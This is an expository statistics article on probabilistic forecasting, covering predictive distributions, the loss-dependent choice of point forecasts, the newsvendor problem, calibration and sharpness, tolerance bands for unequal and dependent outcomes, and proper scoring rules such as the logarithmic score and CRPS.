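# Forecasting with full probability distributions and checking their calibration

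## What a point forecast leaves out

A forecast of an unknown quantity, such as tomorrow's rainfall or next month's sales, is usually a single number, called a point forecast. A probabilistic forecast instead gives a probability distribution, which assigns a probability to every part of the range of possible values. The forecaster issues this distribution, called the predictive distribution, before the outcome is known.

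The same point forecast can describe very different situations. Achim Zeileis, a statistician quoted in the University of Innsbruck's *Statistics* (2026), gives the example of a forecast of 3 mm of rain. It could mean that 2 to 4 mm will almost certainly fall, or that the day will very probably stay dry with a small chance of a downpour, and someone deciding whether to cut hay needs to know which.

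Meteorology has the longest record of probability forecasting. The American Clement Abbe and the Swede Anders Ångström championed it in the early 1900s, according to the Spanish bulletin Tiempo y Clima (2014). In 1965 the US National Weather Service began a nationwide programme of public rain probabilities, which, according to Murphy and Winkler's *Probability forecasting in meteorology*, helped give the field unusually large sets of probability forecasts to check against what happened. The ensemble prediction system followed in 1992. Weather centres make an ensemble, a finite set of simulated outcomes that stands for a distribution, by running a model many times from slightly different starting points. For examples outside meteorology, Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, point to the Bank of England, which issues its quarterly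 inflation forecasts as distributions, and to financial risk management, which largely consists of forecasting the distribution of a portfolio's value.

### Describing a distribution

A predictive distribution is commonly written as a cumulative distribution function, a density, or a quantile function, and for a continuous quantity each determines the other two. The cumulative distribution function $F(y) = P(Y \le y)$ is the probability that the outcome $Y$ is at or below $y$, and it rises from 0 to 1 as $y$ grows. The density $f(y)$ is the slope of $F$, and the area under it between two values is the probability that the outcome falls between them. The quantile function is the inverse of $F$, so the 90% quantile is the value that the outcome has a 90% chance of not exceeding, and the 50% quantile is the median. A central 90% prediction interval runs from the 5% quantile to the 95% quantile.

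Forecasters often pick a family of distributions with a known formula, so they only have to supply a few parameters. These come in three kinds. According to a statistics textbook from TU Delft, the location parameter shifts the distribution along the axis without changing its shape. The scale parameter stretches or squeezes it. Shape parameters change its form, for example how far it leans to one side or how heavy its tails are.

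The normal distribution has only a location $\mu$ and a scale $\sigma$, which happen to be its mean and its standard deviation. Every normal curve is the same symmetric bell, moved and stretched, so its 90% quantile always sits at $\mu + 1.28\sigma$. The skew normal distribution adds a shape parameter $\alpha$:

$$f(y) = \frac{2}{\omega}\,\varphi\!\left(\frac{y-\xi}{\omega}\right)\Phi\!\left(\alpha\,\frac{y-\xi}{\omega}\right)$$

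Here $\xi$ is the location, $\omega$ is the scale, and $\varphi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and cumulative distribution function of the normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. When $\alpha = 0$, the formula reduces to a normal distribution. A positive $\alpha$ gives a long right tail.

A skew-normal distribution with $\alpha = 4$, mean 100 and standard deviation 30 has parameters $\xi \approx 63$ and $\omega \approx 47$. *Distributional Regression for Data Analysis* (Klein, 2023) warns that the parameters of many families are not the mean and variance, and that anyone who reads them that way will misinterpret the model. Compared with a normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation, the skewed one has a median of 95 instead of 100 and a 90% quantile of 141 instead of 138, and a value above 200 is about nine times as likely (0.4% against 0.04%). Skew is common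 in real data. Klein's example is Australian wholesale electricity prices, which are so skewed that an ordinary normal regression is likely to fit them poorly.

### The error measure picks the number

A distribution has a mean, a median and any number of quantiles, and any of them could be the point forecast. The penalty the forecaster faces for errors determines which one to use.

Under squared error, the expected penalty for forecasting $x$ is the variance of the outcome plus $(x - \text{mean})^2$, which is smallest when $x$ is the mean. Under absolute error, raising $x$ slightly increases the error when the outcome is below $x$ and reduces it when the outcome is above, so the expected error is smallest at the median, where half the probability lies on each side. Quantile loss at level $q$ penalizes each unit of error by $q$ when the outcome exceeds the forecast and by $1-q$ when it falls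 short, and its expected value is smallest at the $q$-quantile. For the skewed distribution above, the best point forecast is therefore 100 under squared error, 95 under absolute error and 141 under quantile loss at level 0.9.

Depending on the error measure, a constant forecast can outscore one made with knowledge of the true process. In *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, Gneiting (2009) simulated 100,000 daily values of a volatile asset and compared three forecasters. The statistician knew the process and issued the true mean for each day, the optimist always forecast 5, and the pessimist always forecast 0.05. The statistician had the lowest average squared error, at 5.07 against 7.61 for the pessimist and 22.73 for the optimist. The pessimist had a slightly lower absolute error than the statistician, 0.96 against 0.97. On absolute percentage error, which divides each miss by the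 outcome, the statistician's score was about 18 times the pessimist's. The optimist had the lowest relative error, which divides each miss by the forecast.

The statistician knew everything there was to know, but she issued means, and three of the four measures reward other summaries. When Gneiting let a forecaster with the same knowledge issue the best number for each measure, that forecaster matched the statistician on squared error and beat everyone on the other three. He asks organisers either to announce the error measure beforehand or to name the summary they want and score it with a measure that fits. In three surveys of businesses between 1995 and 2007, 44% to 52% of respondents used absolute percentage error, which tends to reward severe underforecasting.

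### How much to order

A shop must order stock for one period. Demand follows a normal distribution with mean 100. Each unit of demand the shop can't meet costs it 9, and each unit left over costs it 1. How much should it order?

Operations researchers call this the newsvendor problem, after the newspaper seller who has to guess the day's sales. Adding one more unit to an order of size $a$ saves 9 if demand exceeds $a$ and wastes 1 if it doesn't, so it is worthwhile as long as $9(1 - F(a)) > F(a)$, or $F(a) < 0.9$. The best order is therefore the 90% quantile. *Survey of Data-driven Newsvendor* (Chen and Ma, 2024) shows that in general, if each unit short costs $c_u$ and each unit over costs $c_o$, the best order is the quantile at level $q = c_u/(c_u + c_o)$.

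A short proof in *What is the Value of Censored Data?* (2026) rewrites the expected cost as a constant plus

$$(c_u + c_o)\int_0^a (F(z) - q)\,dz .$$

The integrand is negative below the $q$-quantile and positive above it, so the cost falls as the order rises to that quantile and increases beyond it. The shop's cost is ten times the quantile loss at level 0.9, so this loss function has a practical use.

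If the point forecast for demand is 100, the right order is 113 when the standard deviation is 10 and 138 when it is 30.

| Standard deviation of demand | Best order | Average cost at the best order | Average cost when ordering 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 113 | 18 | 40 |
| 30 | 138 | 53 | 120 |

Ordering the mean more than doubles the cost in both rows. Getting the spread wrong also raises the cost. A shop that assumes a standard deviation of 10 when the truth is 30 will order 113, run short a third of the time, and pay about 79 on average, compared with 53 if it had used the correct standard deviation.

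A second shop with the same demand but different costs would need a different number. If each leftover cost it nine times as much as each missed sale, it should order the 10% quantile, which is 87 or 62. Both shops can find their order quantity from the full distribution, but a single quantile works only for the shop whose costs it matches.

### Thresholds and double peaks

Some questions are about whether the outcome will exceed a threshold. If the shop's delivery van holds 130 units, demand exceeds its capacity about once in 740 periods with a standard deviation of 10, and about once in six with a standard deviation of 30. Statisticians call the chance of exceeding a threshold an exceedance probability. Umlauf (2026), in *Nature Reviews Primer*, lists it with quantiles among the quantities that a model of the whole distribution predicts directly.

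Klein studied wasting, meaning low weight for height, among children in the Nigerian state of Kano. A model of average weight for height doesn't describe the children in danger, who are in the lower tail of the distribution. Klein fitted one normal model with a fixed spread and another whose spread could change with age and sex. The data favoured the second model. Compared with it, the fixed-spread model understated the risk of severe wasting in babies under ten months and overstated it in children over forty months.

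The mean can also be a value that hardly ever happens. Suppose the shop has an even chance of winning a large contract. Demand will be normally distributed around 140 if it wins and around 60 if it doesn't, with a standard deviation of 5 in either case. The overall mean is 100, but the chance of demand landing between 90 and 110 is about one in a billion. Reporting the overall standard deviation as well still doesn't describe the distribution adequately. A normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation has a 90% quantile of 152, while the true one is 144.

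Landsgesell, Knoll and Wenzel (2026), in *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models*, plot a data set of this kind. The mean is far from nearly every observation, and a symmetric interval around it would cover mostly empty space. The paper is about neural networks, such as TabPFN and TabICL, that are pre-trained to predict one column of a table from the others. These networks compute an approximate distribution for each case but return only the mean unless the user changes a setting, as the blogger mindfulmodeler points out in *Regression should predict full distributions*. Popular benchmarks encourage reporting only the mean, since they rank regression models mainly on squared error and related metrics.

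### Calibration, coverage and sharpness

A distribution can be wrong in more ways than a single number can, so it needs its own terms to describe its errors. Calibration is agreement between the probabilities a forecaster states and the frequencies that follow. For example, forecasts of a 30% chance of rain are calibrated if it rains on about 30% of those days. Coverage applies this idea to prediction intervals. It is the share of outcomes that fall inside them, which should be close to 90% for 90% intervals. Sharpness is how concentrated the predictive distributions are. It depends only on the forecasts, so you can measure it before you know any outcomes, for instance as the average width of the 90% intervals.

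Gneiting and colleagues use a thought experiment to distinguish these. Each day the atmosphere has a state $\mu$, drawn from $N(0, 1)$, the normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The day's outcome is then drawn from $N(\mu, 1)$. The ideal forecaster sees $\mu$ and issues $N(\mu, 1)$. The climatological forecaster ignores $\mu$ and always issues $N(0, 2)$, the long-run distribution of outcomes. The table adds two forecasters who see $\mu$ but misjudge the spread.

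| Forecaster | Distribution issued | Width of the 90% interval | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | $N(\mu, 1)$ | 3.3 | 90% |
| Climatological | $N(0, 2)$ | 4.7 | 90% |
| Overconfident | $N(\mu, 0.25)$ | 1.6 | 59% |
| Vague | $N(\mu, 4)$ | 6.6 | 99.9% |

The overconfident forecaster is the sharpest of the four and the least trustworthy, since outcomes fall outside its 90% interval four times in ten. The vague forecaster is also miscalibrated. A 90% interval should miss one time in ten, so one that never misses is mislabeled. Landsgesell and colleagues are therefore imprecise when they remark that a forecast with a huge interval can be perfectly calibrated because the truth nearly always falls inside it.

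The other two are harder to separate because both have the right coverage over all the days together. The probability integral transform, which records where each outcome falls within its own predictive distribution, is a more thorough check, but it doesn't distinguish them either. The ideal forecaster's intervals are still preferable, since they are 30% narrower and move with the weather. Gneiting and colleagues therefore set the goal as "maximizing the sharpness of the predictive distributions subject to calibration", which means that narrower intervals count in a forecaster's favour only if the probabilities are calibrated.

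They conjectured, in deliberately loose terms, that the sharpest calibrated forecast is also the true distribution, but found that none of the three forms of calibration they defined was enough on its own to guarantee it. Real forecasters are also seldom perfectly calibrated, so someone has to decide how much miscalibration a narrower interval is worth. For this, Gneiting and Katzfuss (2014), in *Probabilistic Forecasting*, recommend proper scoring rules, which are penalties that assess calibration and sharpness in a single number.

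## When each outcome has its own distribution

In the weather thought experiment of Gneiting and colleagues, the atmosphere takes a new state every day, so each day's outcome comes from a different distribution. Introductory statistics usually starts with the easier case of many draws from one distribution. Some formulas and checks that work there give wrong answers when the distribution changes from one outcome to the next, and the errors are hard to see because they can cancel out over a whole set of forecasts.

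### Four assumptions about outcomes

Let $Y_i$ be the outcome of case $i$ and $x_i$ its predictors, meaning whatever the forecaster knows about the case in advance, such as the season or last week's sales. Forecasters work with four assumptions about how outcomes arise.

| Assumption | Notation | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Independent and identically distributed (iid) | $Y_i \sim F$, independent | Every outcome is a separate draw from one distribution $F$ |
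| Changing mean, iid errors | $Y_i = \mu(x_i) + \varepsilon_i$, with $\varepsilon_i \sim F_0$, independent | The centre moves with the predictors, and the errors around it all come from one distribution |
| Independent but not identical | $Y_i \sim F_i$, independent | Every outcome has its own distribution, which may differ in centre, spread and shape |
| Dependent | $Y_i \mid Y_1, \dots, Y_{i-1} \sim F_i$ | The distribution of each outcome also depends on the outcomes before it |

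Outcomes are independent if learning one of them doesn't change the probabilities for the others.

Ordinary regression assumes that the mean varies from case to case and that the errors are independent and identically distributed. The outcomes therefore have different distributions, but these differ only by a shift, so every 90% interval has the same width. StatMixedML notes in the documentation for its forecasting package XGBoostLSS that fitting by squared error is equivalent to assuming a normal distribution with constant variance. The logarithm of the normal density at $y$ is, up to a constant, $-\log\sigma - (y-\mu)^2/2\sigma^2$. If $\sigma$ is the same for every case, choosing the means to maximize the sum of these terms is the same as minimizing the total squared error. Such a fit can still estimate the means well when the spread varies, but it doesn't show which cases have the larger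 spread.

For outcomes that are independent but not identically distributed, StatMixedML writes $Y_i \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta(x_i))$. All cases share a family $\mathcal{D}$, such as the normal, but the parameters $\theta$ (location, scale and shape) change with the predictors. Statisticians call this distributional regression.

### Identical pairs, different outcomes

People often call a data set iid even though they expect the outcomes to vary with the predictors. They mean that the pairs $(x_i, Y_i)$ are iid, which still allows the distribution of $Y_i$ given $x_i$ to depend on $x_i$.

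Suppose a coin toss decides whether a case is calm or volatile. Calm cases have outcomes from $N(0, 1)$, and volatile cases have outcomes from $N(0, 9)$, with a standard deviation of 3. The pairs of label and outcome are iid because they all come from the same two-step procedure. For someone who never sees the coin, the outcomes are also identically distributed, each following a half-and-half mixture of the two normals. For someone who sees the coin, they are not identically distributed, because the distribution is $N(0, 1)$ for calm cases and $N(0, 9)$ for volatile ones.

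In *A modified Hosmer–Lemeshow goodness-of-fit test for asymmetric links*, Ebrahim, Khattab and El-Kotory (2026) study checks on yes-or-no forecasts. They assume both that the predictors are iid and that each event has its own probability, which the predictors determine.

A forecast can therefore be correct given the information it uses and still omit relevant information. Diebold, Gunther and Tay (1997) note in *Evaluating Density Forecasts* that a correct forecast is at least as good for any user as another correct forecast that uses less information. The mixture is the correct forecast for someone without the label, but anyone who has the label can make a better one.

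### One outcome per distribution

A forecaster sees one outcome from each $F_i$ but never sees $F_i$ itself. An outcome of 4 could have come from $N(4, 0.01)$ or from $N(0, 16)$, and the outcome alone cannot determine which. Fitting a separate $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ to each case fails because the best fit places $\mu_i$ exactly on the outcome and shrinks $\sigma_i$ towards zero, which makes the density at the outcome grow without limit.

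A data set with only categorical predictors, such as sex and region, may contain hundreds of cases with identical predictors. But Ebrahim and El-Kotory (2026), in *Benchmarking Goodness-of-Fit and Calibration Algorithms for Logistic Regression Classifiers*, point out that one continuous predictor, such as age or income, is enough to give almost every case its own combination of values. The classical tests for yes-or-no models compare observed and expected counts within each combination, and they can reject good models far too often unless each combination has many cases.

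One repair of such a test shows how little a single outcome per distribution can reveal. In 1996 the statistician Farrington proposed a correction to the classical Pearson statistic, which adds up squared gaps between outcome and prediction after dividing each by its variance. When each predicted probability $p$ has only one outcome $y$, equal to 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, each case contributes

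$$\frac{(y-p)^2 - (1-2p)(y-p)}{p(1-p)} .$$

If $y = 1$, the numerator is $(1-p)^2 - (1-2p)(1-p) = p(1-p)$. If $y = 0$, it is $p^2 + (1-2p)p$, which is also $p(1-p)$. Every case therefore contributes 1. Ebrahim and colleagues prove that the statistic equals the number of cases for every data set and model, so it can't distinguish a good model from a bad one.

Forecasters can solve this problem by letting cases share parameters. They might assume that $\log \sigma_i = a + b x_i$, so that two numbers, $a$ and $b$, determine the spread of every case. With the calm and volatile labels, there are two standard deviations to learn, and 100 cases of each kind are enough to estimate each one with a standard error of about 7%.

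Sharing assumes that cases with the same predictors have the same distribution, or that cases with similar predictors have similar distributions. Forecasters can only partly test this assumption with the data. If the calm label covers two kinds of day that the forecaster can't tell apart, the best available forecast for a calm day is again a mixture of the two distributions.

### Calm and volatile cases

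In a hypothetical example, three forecasters predict a large set of cases, half calm and half volatile, and all three know the long-run distribution of outcomes. The ideal forecaster also knows which cases are calm and which are volatile, and issues $N(0, 1)$ for the calm ones and $N(0, 9)$ for the volatile ones. The constant-variance forecaster always issues $N(0, 5)$, because 5 is the average of the two variances. The third forecaster always issues the exact long-run distribution, an equal mixture of $N(0, 1)$ and $N(0, 9)$.

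| Forecaster | 90% interval | Coverage, calm | Coverage, volatile | Coverage, all | Average width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | ±1.64 calm, ±4.93 volatile | 90% | 90% | 90% | 6.6 |
| Constant-variance normal | ±3.68 | 99.98% | 78% | 89% | 7.4 |
| Pooled mixture | ±3.85 | 99.99% | 80% | 90% | 7.7 |

The constant-variance interval has a half-width of $1.645 \times \sqrt{5} = 3.68$. That is 3.68 standard deviations for a calm case, so almost no outcomes fall outside, but only 1.23 for a volatile one, so 22% do. The average of the two coverages is 89%, close enough to 90% that the interval looks well calibrated.

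If cases are independent, the overall shortfall of one percentage point reaches twice its standard error only after about 3,500 cases, so an analyst who checks only the overall figure could use this forecaster for years without finding anything wrong. Among volatile cases alone, the shortfall is 12 points, and 25 cases are enough to reach the same threshold.

The mixture forecaster is harder to fault because its overall coverage is exactly right, and more data will not change that. Its intervals are still too wide for calm cases and too narrow for volatile ones. Suppose outcomes above 5 cause damage. The mixture gives a 2.4% chance of such an outcome in every case, while the true chance is 4.8% in a volatile case and about one in 3.5 million in a calm one. Someone who can take precautions in only some cases cannot use the mixture to choose which ones.

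All three distributions have mean 0 and median 0, so the three forecasters issue the same point forecast in every case. Each has an average squared error of 5 and an average absolute error of 1.60, but a proper scoring rule applied to the whole distributions distinguishes them.

### How pooled spreads make heavy tails

The pooled mixture has the same mean and variance as $N(0, 5)$ but a different shape, with more outcomes both near zero and far from it. It puts 47% of outcomes between −1 and 1, compared with 35% for the normal. Outcomes more than four standard deviations from zero (beyond ±8.9) occur about once in 700 cases under the mixture and once in 16,000 under the normal.

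A standard measure of tail weight is kurtosis, the average fourth power of the deviation from the mean divided by the square of the variance. It is 3 for every normal distribution. A normal outcome with variance $\sigma^2$ has an average fourth power of $3\sigma^4$, so if outcomes share a mean while their variances differ, the pool has kurtosis

$$\frac{3\,E[\sigma^4]}{(E[\sigma^2])^2} = 3\left(1 + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\sigma^2)}{(E[\sigma^2])^2}\right).$$

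The second term in the bracket is positive whenever the variances differ, so the pooled normal outcomes then have a kurtosis above 3. For the calm and volatile cases, the kurtosis is $3 \times (1 + 16/25) = 4.92$. If the variances follow an inverse gamma distribution, the pooled distribution is exactly a Student's $t$, the usual textbook model for heavy tails.

Heavy tails in a pool of past errors may therefore mean that each case is prone to extremes, or that each is normal with a spread that changes from case to case. In the second situation, switching every forecast to one fixed $t$ distribution may match the pool quite well but still cover about 80% of volatile outcomes instead of 90%, because the forecasts don't account for which cases are volatile.

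Varying means don't always have this effect. In the weather thought experiment, the mean changed from day to day while the variance stayed at 1. Because the means followed a normal distribution, the pooled outcomes did too.

### Counting events with unequal probabilities

A similar problem arises with yes-or-no events. A forecaster gives 50 events a probability of 0.1 and another 50 a probability of 0.9. All the probabilities are right and the events are independent. On average 50 events will happen, 5 from the first group and 45 from the second, but how far is the count likely to stray from 50?

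An event with probability $p$ has variance $p(1-p)$, which is 0.09 for both groups. The variances of independent events add, so the count has variance 9 and standard deviation 3. An analyst who replaces every probability with the average, 0.5, gets a variance of 0.25 per event, or 25 in total, and a standard deviation of 5.

Counts of this kind follow the Poisson binomial distribution. Tang and Tang (2019), in *The Poisson binomial distribution*, give its variance as

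$$n\,\bar p\,(1-\bar p) - n s^2 ,$$

where $\bar p$ is the average probability and $s^2$ is the average squared distance of the probabilities from it. The first term is the variance of the ordinary binomial distribution, in which all events have the same probability. Here it is 25, and the correction is $100 \times 0.4^2 = 16$. Since the correction is never negative, unequal probabilities can only make a count steadier. Tang and Tang also cite a stronger result by Hoeffding, that for a given mean the binomial is the most spread-out of all these distributions.

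This is consistent with the pairs of probability and outcome being iid. If someone drew 100 events at random from a large pool in which half the events are unlikely and half are likely, the count would have a standard deviation of 5, and so a variance of 25. Of that, 16 comes from chance in how many likely events end up in the sample. But whoever checks a forecaster already has the stated probabilities, which add up to 50, so only the remaining variance of 9 applies.

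### Tolerance bands

A calibration check needs a tolerance band, the range in which an observed frequency could plausibly fall by chance if the forecasts are right. With a common probability of 0.5, the band can run from 40 to 60, since a binomial count falls outside that range 3.5% of the time. With the probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9, a correct forecaster's count falls outside it less than once in a thousand checks. Narrowing the band to 44 to 56 gives roughly the intended false-alarm rate.

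The wide band often fails to detect bad forecasts. Suppose the events that the forecaster puts at 10% really happen 20% of the time, and those at 90% happen 96% of the time. The count will average 58. It will fall outside the band from 44 to 56 about two times in three, but outside the band from 40 to 60 only about one time in five.

Analysts usually avoid most of this problem by sorting events into groups with similar predicted probabilities. The most common such check, the Hosmer–Lemeshow test, uses ten groups. For each group, it divides the squared difference between the observed and expected number of events by the binomial variance at the group's average probability. Ebrahim and colleagues show that this binomial variance exceeds the correct variance by exactly the sum of squared differences between each probability and the group average. The excess is small when a group's probabilities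 are close together, and is less than 1% if they are spread evenly from 0.1 to 0.2.

In 1999 Pigeon and Heyse corrected the variance, but Ebrahim and colleagues found that the corrected test compares its result with the wrong reference distribution. With ten groups, it rejects correct models about 3% of the time instead of the intended 5%. Once they adjusted for this, the corrected and uncorrected tests differed in their power to detect bad models by only 0.001 on average. The correction matters little with ten narrow groups but a great deal when an analyst checks a single total or a few wide groups.

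Narrowing the groups creates another problem. In *Metrics of calibration for probabilistic predictions*, Arrieta-Ibarra, Gujral and colleagues (2022) prove that if the number of events per group stays bounded as the groups narrow, the average squared gap between stated and observed frequencies never falls to zero, even for a perfect forecaster. With predictions spread evenly between 0 and 1 and ten events per group, it settles at 1/60 as the data grows, a typical gap of 13 percentage points in each group.

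They recommend a method without groups, which sorts the events by predicted probability and keeps a running total of outcome minus prediction. If the forecaster is calibrated, the total should stay near zero, and its variance at any point is the sum of $p(1-p)$ over the events so far, so each event enters with its own probability. With many events, the total's largest distance from zero averages about 1.25 times the standard deviation of the final total. Analysts have no group width to choose, so they can't use it to tune the result.

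Simulation can also give the right band. In the simplest version, the analyst treats every stated probability as true, draws a yes or no for each event, records the number of yeses and repeats. For the 100 events above, the simulated counts have a standard deviation of 3, with no special formula needed. Bröcker and Smith (2006), in *Increasing the Reliability of Reliability Diagrams*, introduced a resampling method of this kind for reliability diagrams, which plot observed frequencies against stated probabilities. It shows how far the frequencies would stray if the forecasts were reliable. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2021), in *Stable reliability diagrams for probabilistic classifiers*, extend the approach to diagrams in which an algorithm chooses the groups.

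### When outcomes depend on each other

Volatile cases often come in runs. In financial markets, for example, a day of large price changes tends to follow another. A widely used model, GARCH, makes today's variance depend on yesterday's:

$$h_t = \omega + \alpha\, y_{t-1}^2 + \beta\, h_{t-1} .$$

Here $h_t$ is the variance for day $t$, $y_{t-1}$ is the previous day's outcome, and $\omega$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constant across days. A large outcome raises the next day's variance, and the effect then fades.

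Diebold and colleagues handle dependence by factoring the series' joint density into a product of each outcome's density given the earlier outcomes. For forecasts one step ahead, past outcomes join the predictors, and each outcome again has its own distribution. If the forecaster gets all those distributions right, the probability integral transform values are iid even though the outcomes are neither independent nor identically distributed.

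Real forecasts are rarely that good, and a calibrated forecast doesn't have to be. Pinson, McSharry and Madsen (2010), in *Reliability diagrams for non-parametric density forecasts of continuous variables*, illustrate this with almost 1,000 hours of wind speed at the Horns Rev wind farm off Denmark. They issue the same distribution for every hour and build it from those same hours, so its overall calibration is perfect. But wind speed changes slowly, so a windy spell puts a long run of outcomes near the top of the distribution, and the transform values for nearby hours are similar.

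Dependence between outcomes widens the correct tolerance band, whereas unequal probabilities narrow it. Suppose a forecaster's 90% intervals cover 90% of hours in the long run, but whether one hour falls inside its interval has a correlation of 0.9 with whether the next does, and this correlation decays geometrically as the hours get further apart. Then 1,000 hours give about as much information about coverage as 53 independent hours. The standard deviation of the observed coverage is about 4 percentage points instead of 1, so a result of 86% would be ordinary. In simulations by Pinson and colleagues, bands that preserved the serial correlation were considerably more accurate than bands that treated the hours as iid.

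### Exchangeability

Some interval guarantees require only exchangeability, which means that reordering the outcomes leaves their joint distribution unchanged. Iid outcomes are always exchangeable, but exchangeable outcomes need not be independent. If a single coin toss makes a whole season calm or volatile, the order of the days carries no information, so the days are exchangeable. They aren't independent, because an outcome of 6 on the first day makes a calm season very unlikely. If instead the first 50 days are scheduled to be calm and the next 50 volatile, the outcomes are independent but not exchangeable.

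The guarantee comes from counting ranks. If the absolute sizes of 99 past outcomes and one new outcome are exchangeable, the new one is equally likely to hold any of the 100 ranks from smallest to largest. The chance that it is no larger than the 90th smallest of the past 99 is therefore 90%, whatever the distribution. Conformal methods, which build prediction intervals from the ranks of past errors, rely on this argument. Dimitriadis and colleagues also need independent, or at least exchangeable, cases for their bands, and they warn that real data may not provide them.

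When calm and volatile cases come in random order and their labels are ignored, the outcomes are exchangeable, and the rank method gives an interval of about ±3.85. The mixture forecaster gives the same interval, which has 90% coverage overall but 80% for volatile cases. The rank method guarantees coverage only on average across all cases.

Once we condition on the labels, the outcomes stop being exchangeable, so the guarantee no longer applies. If the past 99 cases were all calm and the next is volatile, the interval will be about ±1.64 and will contain the new outcome only about 42% of the time.

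## Choosing the score that will judge the forecast

Squared error can't distinguish the three forecasters of the calm and volatile cases, and overall coverage barely can. To tell them apart, an evaluator needs a scoring rule, a formula that turns the whole predictive distribution and the outcome into a single number. The number is usually a penalty, so lower is better, and the evaluator averages it over many cases.

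### Proper scoring rules

Suppose a forecaster believes the chance of rain is 0.3, and her penalty is the distance between the probability she states and the outcome, which is 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't. If she states 0.3, her expected penalty is $0.3 \times 0.7 + 0.7 \times 0.3 = 0.42$. If she states 0, it is 0.3, so she does better by not stating what she believes.

Squaring the distance between the stated probability and the outcome solves this. If the true probability is $q$ and the forecaster states $p$, her expected penalty is $(p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$. She controls only the first term, which is zero when she states $q$. This penalty is called the Brier score and dates from 1950.

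For whole distributions, let $S(F, y)$ be the penalty for issuing $F$ when the outcome is $y$. The rule is proper if, for every true distribution $G$ and every alternative $F$,

$$E_{Y \sim G}\,S(G, Y) \;\le\; E_{Y \sim G}\,S(F, Y).$$

A scoring rule is strictly proper if a forecaster expects the lowest penalty only when she issues exactly the distribution she believes in. This applies only to expected penalties, so on a single case a bad forecast can still beat the true distribution by luck.

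The statistician I. J. Good discussed proper scoring rules in 1952, and Winkler and Murphy seem to have coined the word "proper" in 1968. By the 1970s, these rules were used in meteorology, economics and psychology, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025). Gneiting and Raftery prove in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (2005) that any strictly convex function on a set of distributions generates a strictly proper rule, so there are infinitely many. Forecasters of continuous quantities mostly use the logarithmic score and the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS).

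### The logarithmic score

The logarithmic score is minus the logarithm of the predictive density at the outcome:

$$\mathrm{LogS}(F, y) = -\log f(y).$$

To prove that it is proper, let $g$ be the true density. The extra penalty a forecaster expects for issuing $f$ instead of $g$ is

$$E_G\!\left[-\log \frac{f(Y)}{g(Y)}\right] \;\ge\; E_G\!\left[1 - \frac{f(Y)}{g(Y)}\right] \;\ge\; 0.$$

The first step uses $\log t \le t - 1$ for every positive $t$. The second holds because the average of $f/g$ under $g$ is the integral of $f$ over the region where $g$ is positive, which is at most 1. Since $\log t = t - 1$ only at $t = 1$, the extra penalty is zero only if $f$ and $g$ agree, so the rule is strictly proper. The extra penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

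The logarithmic score uses only the forecast's density at the outcome, so probability placed just beside the outcome earns no credit. Under a forecast of $N(0,1)$, the score is 0.92 for an outcome of 0, 2.92 for an outcome of 2 and 13.4 for an outcome of 5. A forecast with zero density at the outcome gets an infinite penalty, which no number of good forecasts can offset.

The score also requires a density, which causes trouble when outcomes can repeat exactly. For example, a forecaster who knows that the recorded values are whole numbers can put a very narrow spike on each one and make the density there as high as she likes. Gneiting and Raftery report that this problem emerged in a 2005 forecasting competition. Rainfall poses a similar difficulty, because a forecast must give positive probability to exactly zero.

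### The continuous ranked probability score

The CRPS works with the cumulative distribution function, so it avoids both problems:

$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F, y) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \left(F(z) - \mathbf{1}\{y \le z\}\right)^2 dz .$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}\{y \le z\}$ is 1 if the outcome $y$ is at or below the threshold $z$ and 0 otherwise. For each $z$, the integrand is the Brier score for the event $y \le z$, and the CRPS integrates these scores over all thresholds.

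The proof of propriety follows from the Brier score. If the true distribution is $G$, the event at threshold $z$ has probability $G(z)$, so its expected Brier score is $(F(z) - G(z))^2 + G(z)(1 - G(z))$. Integrating over $z$ gives the form in which Dombry and Zaoui, in *Distributional regression*, state the result:

$$E_G\,\mathrm{CRPS}(F, Y) = \int (F(z) - G(z))^2\,dz + \int G(z)(1 - G(z))\,dz .$$

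The forecaster can't change the second integral. The first is zero only when $F = G$, so the CRPS is strictly proper for distributions with a finite mean.

A second formula is easier to use with simulated outcomes:

$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F, y) = E|X - y| - \tfrac{1}{2}E|X - X'| ,$$

where $X$ and $X'$ are independent draws from $F$. The distance between two numbers $a$ and $b$ is the length of the stretch of thresholds that separates them, so $E|X - y|$ is the integral of $F + \mathbf{1} - 2F\mathbf{1}$, and $\tfrac12 E|X - X'|$ is the integral of $F - F^2$. Subtracting leaves $F^2 - 2F\mathbf{1} + \mathbf{1}$, which equals $(F - \mathbf{1})^2$ because an indicator is its own square.

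For an ensemble, the two expectations are averages. If three members forecast 2, 4 and 9 and the outcome is 5, the average distance to the outcome is $(3 + 1 + 4)/3 = 2.67$. The average distance between two members drawn with replacement is $2(2 + 7 + 5)/9 = 3.11$. The CRPS is the first average minus half the second, $2.67 - 1.56 = 1.11$, in the same units as the outcome. If all members agree, the second term is zero and the CRPS is the absolute error, so the CRPS can compare a point forecast with a distribution.

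For a normal forecast with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, Gneiting and Raftery give a closed form. With $z = (y - \mu)/\sigma$,

$$\mathrm{CRPS}(N(\mu, \sigma^2), y) = \sigma\left[z\,(2\Phi(z) - 1) + 2\varphi(z) - \frac{1}{\sqrt{\pi}}\right].$$

For a forecast of $N(0,1)$, the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) is 0.23 if the outcome is 0, 1.45 if it is 2 and 4.44 if it is 5. Far from the centre, the CRPS grows linearly with distance, while the logarithmic score grows quadratically.

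### Quantile and interval scores

Some forecasters issue only a few quantiles. The quantile loss from the newsvendor problem, which many authors call the quantile score, is proper for a single quantile. For a forecast $r$ of the $q$-quantile, it is

$$\mathrm{QS}_q(r, y) = (\mathbf{1}\{y \le r\} - q)(r - y).$$

Its link with the CRPS is an integral over all levels:

$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F, y) = 2\int_0^1 \mathrm{QS}_q(F^{-1}(q), y)\,dq .$$

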